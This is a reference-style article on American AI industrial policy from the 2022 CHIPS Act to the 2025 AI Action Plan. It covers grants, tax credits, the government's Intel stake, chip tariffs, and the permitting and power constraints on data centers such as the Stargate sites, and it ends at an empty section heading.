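# American AI industrial policy from the CHIPS Act to the 2025 AI Action Plan

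## Industrial policy, techno-nationalism and the sequence of US measures

American AI industrial policy consists of federal measures, dating from 2022, that promote chip manufacturing, data center construction and the sale of American AI abroad. It began with the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed that summer to subsidize semiconductor factories. The second Trump administration added government shareholdings, faster permits for data centers and a program to export American AI products. Alongside these measures, export controls require companies to get a government license to send advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China and some other countries. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have cited competition with China as a reason for these policies. Whether the measures form a single strategy depends partly on the definitions of "industrial policy" and "techno-nationalism",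 terms that writers use loosely.

### What counts as industrial policy

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines industrial policies as those that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal. In other words, the government acts to change what an economy produces, or where, in favor of chosen industries, though officials rarely say which industries they are not promoting. A tax credit for chip factories fits this definition, but a corporate tax cut for every company does not.

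Industrial policy tools differ mainly in who chooses the recipient and who bears the cost. With a grant, officials pick a project and pay part of its cost. A tax credit cuts a company's taxes by a percentage of its spending, and any company that meets the criteria can claim it. With equity, the government receives shares, so taxpayers gain or lose with the company. Permits and public land cost the Treasury little but may harm neighbors or the environment. Trade measures include tariffs and help for exporters. Juhász and colleagues also count worker training, exemptions from regulation and even business roundtables as industrial policy, on the grounds that officials' attention is scarce.

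The economic case for industrial policy starts from market failures. A company that buys all its chips from one foreign supplier may save money while making the whole country more vulnerable, and it has no reason to take that vulnerability into account. Markets can also fail to coordinate investment. A chip plant may be profitable only if specialist suppliers set up nearby, and the suppliers may come only if the plant is built. Finally, some public goods serve particular industries, so a government that provides them has to choose which industries to help, as when it decides which mine or steelworks to build a port near.

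Critics mostly accept this theory but doubt that it works in practice. Officials may not know where the market failures are, and companies may win the money by lobbying. Juhász and colleagues reply that a government doesn't need to pick winners consistently if it can stop supporting the losers. Their American example is two companies that the Energy Department backed with loans or loan guarantees. The solar company Solyndra failed, while Tesla survived and became enormous.

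They also report that recent studies, which handle cause and effect better than older ones, tend to find that industrial policy shifts resources in the intended direction. This tests only whether the policy is effective, and a subsidy can produce more steel when the real market failure was in pharmaceuticals. A company may also collect a subsidy for a factory it would have built anyway, so economists ask about additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy.

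### Techno-nationalism and its neighbors

Park (2022), in *The Review Article on Technonationalism*, traces the term "techno-nationalism" to a 1987 essay in *The Atlantic* by Robert Reich, later US labor secretary. Reich was writing about an attempt by Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, to buy Fairchild, an American chipmaker that supplied the US military. The defense and commerce secretaries and the CIA objected on national security grounds, and Fairchild called off the deal. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, an oil-services group with French roots, so foreign ownership alone can hardly have been the worry. Reich described techno-nationalism but did not endorse it. In the 1990s, *The Perils Of Techno-Globalism* listed his writings among the main supports for the opposing view.

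According to Ostry and Nelson's *Techno-nationalism and techno-globalism* (1995), governments increasingly believed that long-term wealth depends on superior technical skill, so they helped likely winners, at the risk of trade and subsidy wars. A synopsis of Nelson's 1993 volume on national innovation systems, from the bookseller Powell's, defines techno-nationalism more precisely. It is the belief that the technological capabilities of a nation's firms are a key source of their competitive strength, and that these capabilities are in some sense national and national action can build them.

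That version leaves out security. The political scientist Richard Samuels, whose work on Japan is summarized by Park, put security at the center. Combining the two gives the definition that best fits the American case. Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and prosperity depend on its own technological strength, so the state should build and protect that strength.

Some writers define techno-nationalism more strictly. The think tank New America includes the belief that competition with China is zero-sum. Lynn and Salzman (2022), in *Technology Globalization and Techno-nationalism*, trace a similar assumption back to the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List. It seems better to leave this belief out, because whether one country's gain is the other's loss is an empirical question that shouldn't be settled by definition.

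Techno-globalism, the rival view, holds that technology crosses borders too easily for any state to keep and that countries gain more by exchanging it. *Science and Technology in a Global Commons* (Lynn and Salzman, 2023) supports this view with historical examples. China failed to keep its silk and ironmaking secrets, and England's bans on machinery exports and artisan emigration did little more than delay the spread of industrial technology by a few years. This history is weaker support than it looks, because a delay of a few years would matter a great deal in AI and is roughly what supporters of export controls hope for.

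Protectionism overlaps with techno-nationalism, but either can exist without the other. American sugar quotas protect domestic producers and have nothing to do with technology. Park distinguishes protectionist techno-nationalism, which keeps foreign companies out, from an "innovationist" kind, which lets some of them in so that the host country can absorb what they know. Juhász and colleagues find that industrial policy today is typically export-oriented.

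Technological sovereignty, a more modest goal, is a state's ability to obtain and use the technologies it needs without one-sided dependence on another state. A country can have it without being ahead of everyone else, and can import a lot provided it has alternatives. In *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy*, Edler, Blind and colleagues link the term's rise to competition between political systems, and place themselves between a naive globalism that ignores the risks of collaboration and a near autarky that ignores its own costs. *Sovereign AI* (2025) likewise treats AI sovereignty as a matter of degree.

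### A foreign factory and a private project

Under the CHIPS Act, Washington paid Taiwan's TSMC to build a chip plant in the United States. This is industrial policy because the term is defined by what an economy produces and where, regardless of who owns the companies. Margaret Thatcher's government did much the same when it offered Japanese carmakers financial incentives to invest in Britain.

A subsidized foreign plant is probably best described as techno-nationalist in purpose and only partly so in effect. It can't be techno-nationalist on the protectionist reading, but it can on the innovationist reading if it leaves behind skills, suppliers and production that the host country could rely on in a crisis. Lynn and Salzman's doubts about the nationality of multinational companies can be used to argue either way. They quote a Ford chief executive of the 1990s who said that Ford wasn't strictly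 an American company, which suggests that a plant's location matters more than its owner's nationality. But they also point out that multinationals quickly move innovations between countries, so a plant on American soil doesn't guarantee that the know-how stays there.

OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented Stargate, a private data center venture, at the White House in January 2025. If the president only hosts such an announcement, that is very little industrial policy, even under a definition broad enough to include roundtables. If officials then offer land, speed up permits or solve a problem with the power supply, that counts as industrial policy because it changes the incentives to build. The policy should therefore be measured by how much of the building depended on the government's help, not by the announced investment total.

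A paper excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily objects that the usual definition of technological sovereignty assumes that public authorities hold it, even though a few digital companies control much of the critical technology. So a country can host a great deal of computing capacity and still have limited say over how it is used.

Export controls are techno-nationalist because they protect a technological lead, but their main purpose is to limit what another country can make. They count as industrial policy only to the extent that they also steer production or sales at home.

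### The measures in order

The sequence below runs from the CHIPS Act to January 2026, by which time Washington had used every tool described above.

| Date | Measure | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | Grants, loans and a tax credit for chip factories |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Export controls |
| January 2025 | Biden's "AI diffusion" rule | Export controls, with limits on chip sales to most countries |
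| January 2025 | Biden's order on AI infrastructure | Federal land and permits |
| January 21, 2025 | Stargate announcement | Private capital with presidential backing |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump's order on American leadership in AI | Mandate for an action plan |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department drops the diffusion rule | Looser export controls |
| July 2025 | Larger tax credit for chip factories | Tax credit |
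| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommendations |
| July 23, 2025 | Order on data center permitting | Permits, land and financial support |
| July 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14320 on AI exports | Export promotion |
| August 2025 | Federal stake of about 10% in Intel | Equity |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200 chip for China | Looser export controls |
| January 2026 | 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips | Tariff |

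### The AI Action Plan

The Action Plan comes closest to an official statement of the whole policy. President Trump ordered it on January 23, 2025, with a 180-day deadline. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, credits the plan to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing.

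The three pillars of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. ExecutiveGov reported that the White House counted more than 90 federal actions across them. On the plan's summary page, 15 of the 30 headings fall under innovation, and many have little to do with industrial policy (deepfakes in court, for example). The core industrial sections are fairly short. In the full text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the section on streamlined permitting has seven recommended actions, the one on restoring chip manufacturing has two, and the one on exporting American AI has one. The number of actions is a poor guide to importance, though, since the single export recommendation became an executive order the day the plan was released.

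The language around the 2025 AI Action Plan is openly competitive. The White House page opens with "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) quotes the aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." In the White House (2025) press release, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable." This aim goes well beyond technological sovereignty, which a country can have without dominating others.

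The Plan has little legal force. Its recommendations create no duties for companies. They can carry considerable weight within the government because they express the president's wishes, but agencies still need statutory authority to write binding rules and money from Congress to spend. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, by a participant in the drafting, describes a deliberate choice to work with the tools the government already had. Many of the recommendations are also weakly worded. For example, agencies should "explore" a nationwide water permit for data centers or "convene" companies to discuss drone supply chains.

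By the January 2026 hearing, the results were predictably mixed. In line with the Plan's recommendations, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had offered up to $100 million for remotely operated, AI-enabled laboratories and committed $75 million to open AI models for science, with Nvidia contributing another $77 million. But Congress had not passed the bill needed to make the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, permanent in law.

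### What Trump kept from Biden

Much of the policy predates the Plan. The first Trump administration moved to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from American chip technology in 2019, and Biden's officials tightened the restrictions on China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) pairs the CHIPS Act, an effort to build capacity at home, with export controls that limit China's access. In 2025 Kratsios described nearly the same pairing as "a strategy of both promotion and protection," as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

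The terms of support changed more than the goal of making chips in the United States. Biden's Commerce Department had asked applicants for large CHIPS grants to plan for needs such as child care. The AI Action Plan calls for removing "extraneous policy requirements" and stressing the return to taxpayers. It also treats AI regulation mainly as an obstacle. Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the task of testing models for security risks and gained that of ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

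The AI Action Plan breaks most sharply with earlier policy on foreign buyers. Biden's diffusion rule would have rationed advanced chips to most of the world. The Plan calls for selling the AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance." The layers of the stack, on which an AI service rests, are chips and data centers, data, models, security and applications. Several companies would jointly offer every layer in a full-stack export package.

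### Three premises

No official document sets out the reasoning behind all this in one place. The following reconstruction is this reference's own:

1. The United States must make advanced chips at home, and that takes public support.
2. Computing capacity must stand on American soil, and government should clear the way for private capital to build it.
3. Foreign use of American AI secures the American lead.

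The Plan's text supports each of them. It calls for bringing chip manufacturing back to the US to protect supply chains from foreign rivals. It blames permitting rules for making it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure fast enough, and warns that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to America's rivals.

Someone could accept one premise and reject the others. The case for domestic chips depends on how much production the subsidies add, and on whether a plant in Arizona reduces dependence if the key expertise stays in Taiwan. The data center premise depends on whether permits were what held builders back, rather than a lack of electricity, equipment or local consent. The export premise assumes that foreign customers will stay once they have bought. It is also in tension with the export controls, since officials have to decide which buyers strengthen the United States and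 which strengthen a rival.

Exporting AI packages in which every layer is American also conflicts with the argument for domestic chips. The US government wants factories at home because it considers reliance on foreign suppliers dangerous, yet it hopes other countries will rely on American suppliers. Those countries can apply the same reasoning. *Sovereign AI* cites a 2025 European Commission report that calls for investment to reduce dependence on outside providers of AI and cloud services, and a government that takes this seriously has reason to be wary of an all-American package.

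## Paying for chip factories: the CHIPS Act and the move to government shareholding

When President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, East Asia made most of the world's chips. The US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to about 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). American companies still led in chip design and much of the chipmaking equipment, but the Senate Commerce Committee warned in a summary of the bill that the country could not make the most advanced chips in large numbers. Those chips came mainly from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which also made most of the processors used to train AI models. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so a blockade or a war could cut off the supply. Manufacturers had already run short of much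 simpler chips during the pandemic.

### What the Act pays for

The Act appropriated $52.7 billion. Most of the $280 billion often cited as its size is authorization, mainly for science, which agencies can't spend unless later Congresses appropriate the money, up to a set amount. Later budget deals gave the research programs tens of billions less than the Act had authorized, so the $280 billion figure badly overstates the money involved.

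The Commerce Department received $50 billion of the appropriation, with $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. It can give the factory money as grants or use up to $6 billion of it to support up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees, because the budget is charged only for the expected loss on a loan. By July 2026, only three companies had agreed to loans, worth $6.8 billion, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress.

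A company seeking a grant first signs a preliminary agreement, and Commerce checks its finances and plans before making a final award. Commerce then pays in installments as the company reaches milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment, and can demand money back if the company misses the final deadline. For 27 of the first 40 projects, the company also had to share profits above a threshold. GAO explains that this was meant to stop applicants from understating their expected profits to get bigger grants. For ten years, recipients also may not expand production in China of chips more advanced than the 28-nanometer generation, which dates from around 2011.

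### The tax credit

The tax credit goes to any company that builds a qualifying plant for chips or chipmaking equipment. The Act set it at 25% of the investment, and the July 2025 budget law raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025. Construction has to begin by the end of 2026.

Suppose a company builds a $20 billion factory and the whole cost qualifies, though in practice some costs, such as land, do not. A 10% grant is a reasonable assumption, since Samsung's award in Texas covers 12.8% of its planned investment.

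| Support | Amount | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of 10% | $2 billion | 10% |
| Credit at 25% | $5 billion | 25% |
| Credit at 35% | $7 billion | 35% |
| Grant plus 25% credit | $7 billion | 35% |
| Grant plus 35% credit | $9 billion | 45% |

The last two rows assume, probably correctly, that the grant doesn't reduce the cost on which the company computes its credit. The credit is a percentage of the property's tax basis, which is roughly what the company paid for it. Since the 2017 tax law, a corporation generally must count a government grant as taxable income, which leaves the basis at $20 billion. If the grant were tax-free, the basis would fall to $18 billion and the 35% credit to $6.3 billion.

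Commerce took the expected credit into account when it set grant sizes, but it had signed all the largest awards by January 2025, when the credit's rate was still 25%. The higher rate adds $2 billion in credit for a $20 billion factory that a company may already have been building. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced.

The credit also has no spending cap. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $24 billion through 2031, according to the American Institute of Physics. At a 25% credit rate, that implies less than $100 billion of qualifying investment. TSMC alone now plans to invest $165 billion in the United States. If half of that qualified at 35%, TSMC's credit would be about $29 billion, more than the original estimate for the whole industry.

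### What the money has built

By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects. Four of the companies account for roughly four-fifths of the funding.

| Company | Award | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion grant, later exchanged for shares | Newest Arizona plant scheduled for volume production in late 2025; Ohio plant delayed from 2026 to 2030 |
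| TSMC | $6.6 billion grant, $5 billion loan | First Arizona plant in production; second due in 2027, a year later than first planned |
| Micron | $6.4 billion grant | Work on first New York plant began in January 2026; opening delayed from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion grant | New plant in Taylor, Texas, missed its planned 2024 start |

By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of what it had awarded. That percentage overstates progress because $7.9 billion went to Intel, largely under special terms agreed in August 2025. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid out about 22% of its awards. GAO counted 24 completed milestones at the other companies and 125 still in progress, nine of them behind schedule, though none had passed its contractual deadline.

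The companies gave various reasons for the delays. Some had waited for the grants, since Commerce announced its first final award only in September 2024, two years after the Act. TSMC couldn't find enough workers in Arizona who knew how to install the equipment, and planned to bring some from Taiwan. Micron had to deal with more than 200 acres of wetlands. Intel cited market demand and said in July 2025 that it might cancel the Ohio plant if it couldn't find more customers. TSMC, by contrast, brought its second plant forward from 2028 because of demand for AI chips.

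### How much of this did the Act cause?

The best evidence so far concerns jobs. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) used quarterly payroll data to measure how employment changed in counties likely to benefit, then subtracted the change in comparable counties. They first compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with other counties that had high-tech industries. They then compared counties with fabrication plants, the main target of the funding, with counties that had other kinds of chip facility.

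Erten and colleagues estimate that the Act added 110 chip jobs per county in the first comparison and 180 in the second. Nationally, they estimate that it added roughly 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in chipmaking and 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries. The evidence on total employment and GDP in these counties was mixed.

The timing is a possible weakness. Hiring picked up in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, more than a year before the Act became law. Erten and colleagues interpret this as companies hiring because they expected subsidies. But 2021 was also a year of severe chip shortages, which gave chipmakers a reason to hire anyway. The second comparison only partly addresses this problem, because capacity was shortest at fabrication plants.

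The study doesn't estimate how much factory investment the Act caused, or at what cost. Company announcements can't settle this either, because they don't show what a company would have built without the money, and a company that hopes for a grant has an incentive to call it decisive. The announced dates and sums also change. AIP reported in 2022 that Intel had committed $20 billion to Ohio and might expand this to $100 billion with help from the Act, but the Ohio plant now won't open until 2030.

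Companies announced several plants before the Act passed, including Samsung's in Taylor and a GlobalFoundries plant in New York, both in 2021. Congress was already debating the subsidy by then, so these early announcements don't prove that it was wasted. According to local press, GlobalFoundries held back its construction plans until the Act passed. Still, Commerce could have tested more strictly whether projects would have gone ahead without the subsidy. GAO lists "degree to which incentives are necessary" among the selection criteria for materials and equipment projects, but not among those for the chip factories that received most of the money.

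Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, wanted better terms and suggested in June 2025 that grants should cover 4% of a project or less. TSMC and Micron got below that share by promising to invest more, though Micron's grant also rose by $275 million. If the companies keep their promises, each grant dollar will support more factory investment, but every extra dollar of qualifying investment also earns the tax credit.

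Supporters usually answer complaints about cost by saying that the factories are insurance, so it's unfair to compare them with the cheapest supplier in normal times. This seems right in principle, and the pandemic showed how expensive a shortage can be. But the American plants provide that insurance only if they can keep running when Taiwan is cut off, and for that they need skilled staff, materials and packaging.

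### Intel's grants become shares

The AI Action Plan's short section on chip manufacturing calls for a better return for taxpayers, fewer side conditions, and a Commerce Department review of its grant and research programs so that they bring AI tools into chipmaking faster. Commerce has since removed childcare requirements from some awards, and within a month of the Plan's release it was taking shares as its return.

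In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. The government covered the $8.9 billion price with money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Intel's shares had closed at $24.80, so the government had a paper gain of $1.9 billion on the first day, Fortune (2025) reported. Lutnick argued that the Biden administration had already committed the money, so taxpayers might as well get equity for it, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025).

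The government has no seat on Intel's board and, with limited exceptions, must vote as the board recommends. It also holds a five-year warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant makes it expensive for Intel to sell the factories.

In return, Intel got its money sooner and shed most of its obligations under the factory grants. Commerce gave up its share of any excess profits and its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid. It also removed the remaining construction milestones. Under the new terms, a project counts as complete once Intel has spent the amount of the award. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce considers all of its funded projects complete, including the unfinished plant in Ohio.

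The Intel deal has done very well as an investment. The government's stake was worth about $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, according to GAO, and the paper gain exceeds all the direct funding that Commerce has awarded to chip projects. The deal looks weaker as industrial policy, because the government gave up its main means of making Intel build factories.

The legality of taking shares is also in doubt. The law behind the grants provides for direct funding, loans and loan guarantees, and doesn't mention shares. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, argues that Congress has allowed only a few agencies to take equity, such as the International Development Finance Corporation. The administration interprets the CHIPS Act and other supply chain laws as letting it ask for shares in exchange for grants. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress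 or a later administration could void the deal.

An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department, with a hearing set for December 10, 2026. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes documents from the case that WIRED first reported. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce lawyer told its finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Earlier that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Paisner alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment.

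These documents make the charge of political favoritism more credible. The government now owns part of one chipmaker while setting tariffs and export rules for all of them. Taylor-Kale, a Pentagon official under Biden, warns of favoritism but would keep equity as a tool, arguing that private investors neglect some industries that matter for defense. The proposed remedy is for Congress to define when the government may take a stake and to outlaw conflicts of interest. That would address the concern about favoritism better than a ban on government stakes, which would also rule out deals that give taxpayers a fair return.

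### Later stakes and the research money

Commerce has made shares a regular condition of new awards. USA Rare Earth, which is developing a mine and magnet factories, gave the department equity worth $277 million for a grant of the same size, and warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements, another magnet maker, and affiliates of the metal refiner Crucible Metals also gave equity. Taylor-Kale counted about 30 such deals across the government by July 2026.

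The research program has changed even more. Commerce canceled $7.8 billion of awards out of the $11 billion Congress had appropriated. Most of that was for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to receive $7.4 billion to run a national semiconductor research center. The Justice Department had concluded that Commerce had no specific authority to create such a corporation. GAO found that Commerce lost at least two years of planning time by changing its approach, and still had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

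The new awards go mostly to individual companies. Three total $900 million, including $500 million for SandboxAQ to search for chipmaking materials with AI, which fits the Action Plan's call for AI tools in chipmaking. In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven more companies for up to $874 million. The money would support work on memory, packaging and optical links between chips, with up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries (Jamison, 2026, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*). Commerce expects to receive equity in all seven companies, but the letters are only preliminary.

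The cancellations are hardest to defend in packaging, the step that cuts a finished wafer into chips, then connects and encloses them so they can be used. For advanced AI chips, this step is difficult and happens mostly in Asia, so a chip made in Arizona may still have to cross the Pacific. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona with CHIPS money, but has moved the start of production from 2027 to 2028. Commerce ended one of three $100 million awards for packaging research and stopped paying on another, whose recipient halted work in February 2026. The July letters may repair some of this.

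### Chip tariffs

Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs would bring factories home without subsidies. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% chip tariff under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The tariff is much narrower than his argument suggested. It covers only certain high-performance logic chips and exempts seven uses, including American data centers, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

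The data center exemption removes most of the tariff's effect. Importers brought in about $143 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid little of the tariff on them, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. The administration has in effect chosen cheap imported hardware for AI companies over protection for domestic chipmakers. That is probably sensible while American plants can't meet the demand, but it means the government still supports domestic chipmaking mainly through subsidies rather than tariffs.

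This could change after a Commerce review of the exemption, which was due on July 1, 2026, and had not appeared by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies that would pay much of the tariff, estimates that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. Lutnick plans a broader chip tariff that would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Officials would have to decide which commitments count and check whether companies keep them, much as they did with the grant milestones that they dropped for Intel.

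## Data centers and electricity: Stargate, permits and federal land

The tariff exemption for data centers fits the second premise of American AI policy, that computing capacity must be in the United States. The federal government doesn't pay for data centers the way it pays for chip factories. It assumes that companies can raise the money and mainly lack electricity and permission to build. That seems mostly right, but states, counties and utilities control many of the approvals.

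### Why power matters more than money

Developers measure a data center by the electric power it can draw. A one-gigawatt site running at 90% of capacity uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. An average American household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the site needs as much electricity as about 750,000 homes. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) also gives 750,000 homes per gigawatt, citing it as a utility rule of thumb, while Reuters (2026) uses about 1 million. OpenAI has leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth, Ohio. At 750,000 homes per gigawatt, it would use the same amount of electricity as 7.5 million homes, far more than Ohio has.

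Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of an AI data center campus. The Portsmouth power plant and transmission lines should cost about $37 billion, while the campus is due to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Chips lose value quickly, so a company with idle chips will pay a lot to get power sooner. But spending more can't easily speed up a slow grid connection or make up for a missing permit.

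Construction ran ahead of power permits at Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Texas. The first permit for on-site gas power covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas then stopped issuing such permits for two months and did not approve a 2.6-gigawatt plant for the site until November 2026, when construction was well underway (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). The plant will use 620 small gas engines, probably to avoid the long waiting lists for large turbines.

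Money is also a constraint. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts at Portsmouth, and has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons its 20-year lease and the owner has to sell the site at a loss. This suggests that lenders didn't think OpenAI's promise to pay rent was enough. The guarantee also concentrates risk, because a slump in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales just as the guarantee came due.

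### What became of Stargate

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, announced Stargate in January 2025. They planned to invest $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years. The money was private and didn't need presidential approval, although *Trump Set to Approve $500 Billion Deal to Build Huge AI Datacenters* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) described the president as preparing to approve the investment. Trump contributed publicity and a promise to help with electricity. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024.

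Since then Stargate has become a label for many separate deals, which makes it hard to check progress against the $500 billion. At the New Mexico site, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The announced costs also aren't comparable across sites. OpenAI's planned site in Georgia is larger than many others, at 3.2 gigawatts, but its announced cost is only $30 billion, which probably excludes the chips.

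| OpenAI site | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Partly in operation; largest part of $89.5 billion of active data center construction in the state |
| Shackelford County, Texas (Frontier) | Under construction; full gas permit granted in November |
| New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Under construction; $165 billion planned; power late |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Lease signed in August; first 0.8 of 10 gigawatts due in 2028 |
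| Georgia | Announced in July, with commitments to residents |

The Abilene figure comes from Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, and the Georgia plans come from Collins's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (2026).

Project Jupiter is in the most trouble. After protests and lawsuits, Oracle tried to calm opponents by promising 2 gigawatts of renewable energy for New Mexico, though the data center will still run on gas (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*). GenK's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate* (2026) reported that by October the power supply was so late that Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to argue that events beyond its control excuse a breach of contract. In September, *Trump's Stargate AI Project in Huge Trouble* (Wilkins, 2026) had described Oracle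 as bracing for an $18 billion blow from a Stargate data center.

### Two orders on permits and land

Biden and Trump both signed orders in 2025 to speed up data center construction. Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered federal land on strict terms. Trump revoked it six months later with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which covers far more projects and imposes much lighter requirements on them.

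| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Data centers able to train leading AI models, on federal sites, and their power supply | Any AI data center adding over 100 megawatts of demand; also large power, chip and networking projects |
| Environmental review | One shared review for all sites, with dedicated staff | New exemptions, faster timetables and looser pollution rules |
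| Federal land | At least three sites each from the Defense and Energy Departments, if possible; tenants pay market value | Interior and Energy offer sites after consulting industry; Defense leases land on bases competitively |
| Power | New clean power, matched to use hour by hour | No clean power condition |
| Labor | Prevailing wages, apprentices and union agreements count in choosing tenants | No labor condition |

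Hourly matching was Biden's toughest condition. A company couldn't offset gas burned at night by buying surplus solar power at noon, so it would have needed nuclear or geothermal plants, a lot of storage, or gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Tenants also had to plan to use American-made chips, let the government's AI Safety Institute study their models, and offer spare computing power to small firms. Each condition had a reasonable purpose, but together they would have made it hard to meet the order's target of full operation by the end of 2027.

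Trump's order works mainly through the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions. The order tells agencies to create "categorical exclusions," which exempt data center work that normally does little harm from detailed study. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA, so a company could receive a large federal loan without a NEPA review. Under FAST-41, a 2015 law, officials can publish a project's permit timetable and coordinate the agencies involved.

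The order also calls for agencies to consult once on how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species, and for the Army to consider a nationwide water and wetlands permit for data centers. Its list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar. The Commerce Department must also set up financial support, which could include grants and loans, but Congress still has to provide the money.

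These changes have limited effect because NEPA applies only to federal actions. A data center built on private land with private money usually needs no NEPA review unless it requires something like a federal wetlands permit. Texas delayed Frontier's gas plant, and no federal order could have made the state act faster.

### The grid and the workers

The AI Action Plan's second pillar, on infrastructure, repeats most of the permitting order and adds proposals for the grid. It claims that American energy capacity has "stagnated since the 1970s," but US generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980. Electricity demand, however, was nearly flat for about 15 years from the mid-2000s, so utilities were no longer used to building quickly.

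The Plan would keep old power plants open, get more out of existing lines and connect "dispatchable" plants, which can run on demand, as fast as possible. It also suggests having large users cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. This idea is promising because grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours a year. A data center that can switch to backup power or delay some work during those hours needs less new capacity. SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing Portsmouth, has promised something similar in emergencies.

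The Plan calls for a national effort to identify shortages of electricians and cooling technicians, followed by training programs and apprenticeships. It provides no new money for this work, and training an electrician typically takes four or five years. The programs would therefore be too slow for sites due in 2028, though they could help those planned for the 2030s.

### What the federal sites have led to

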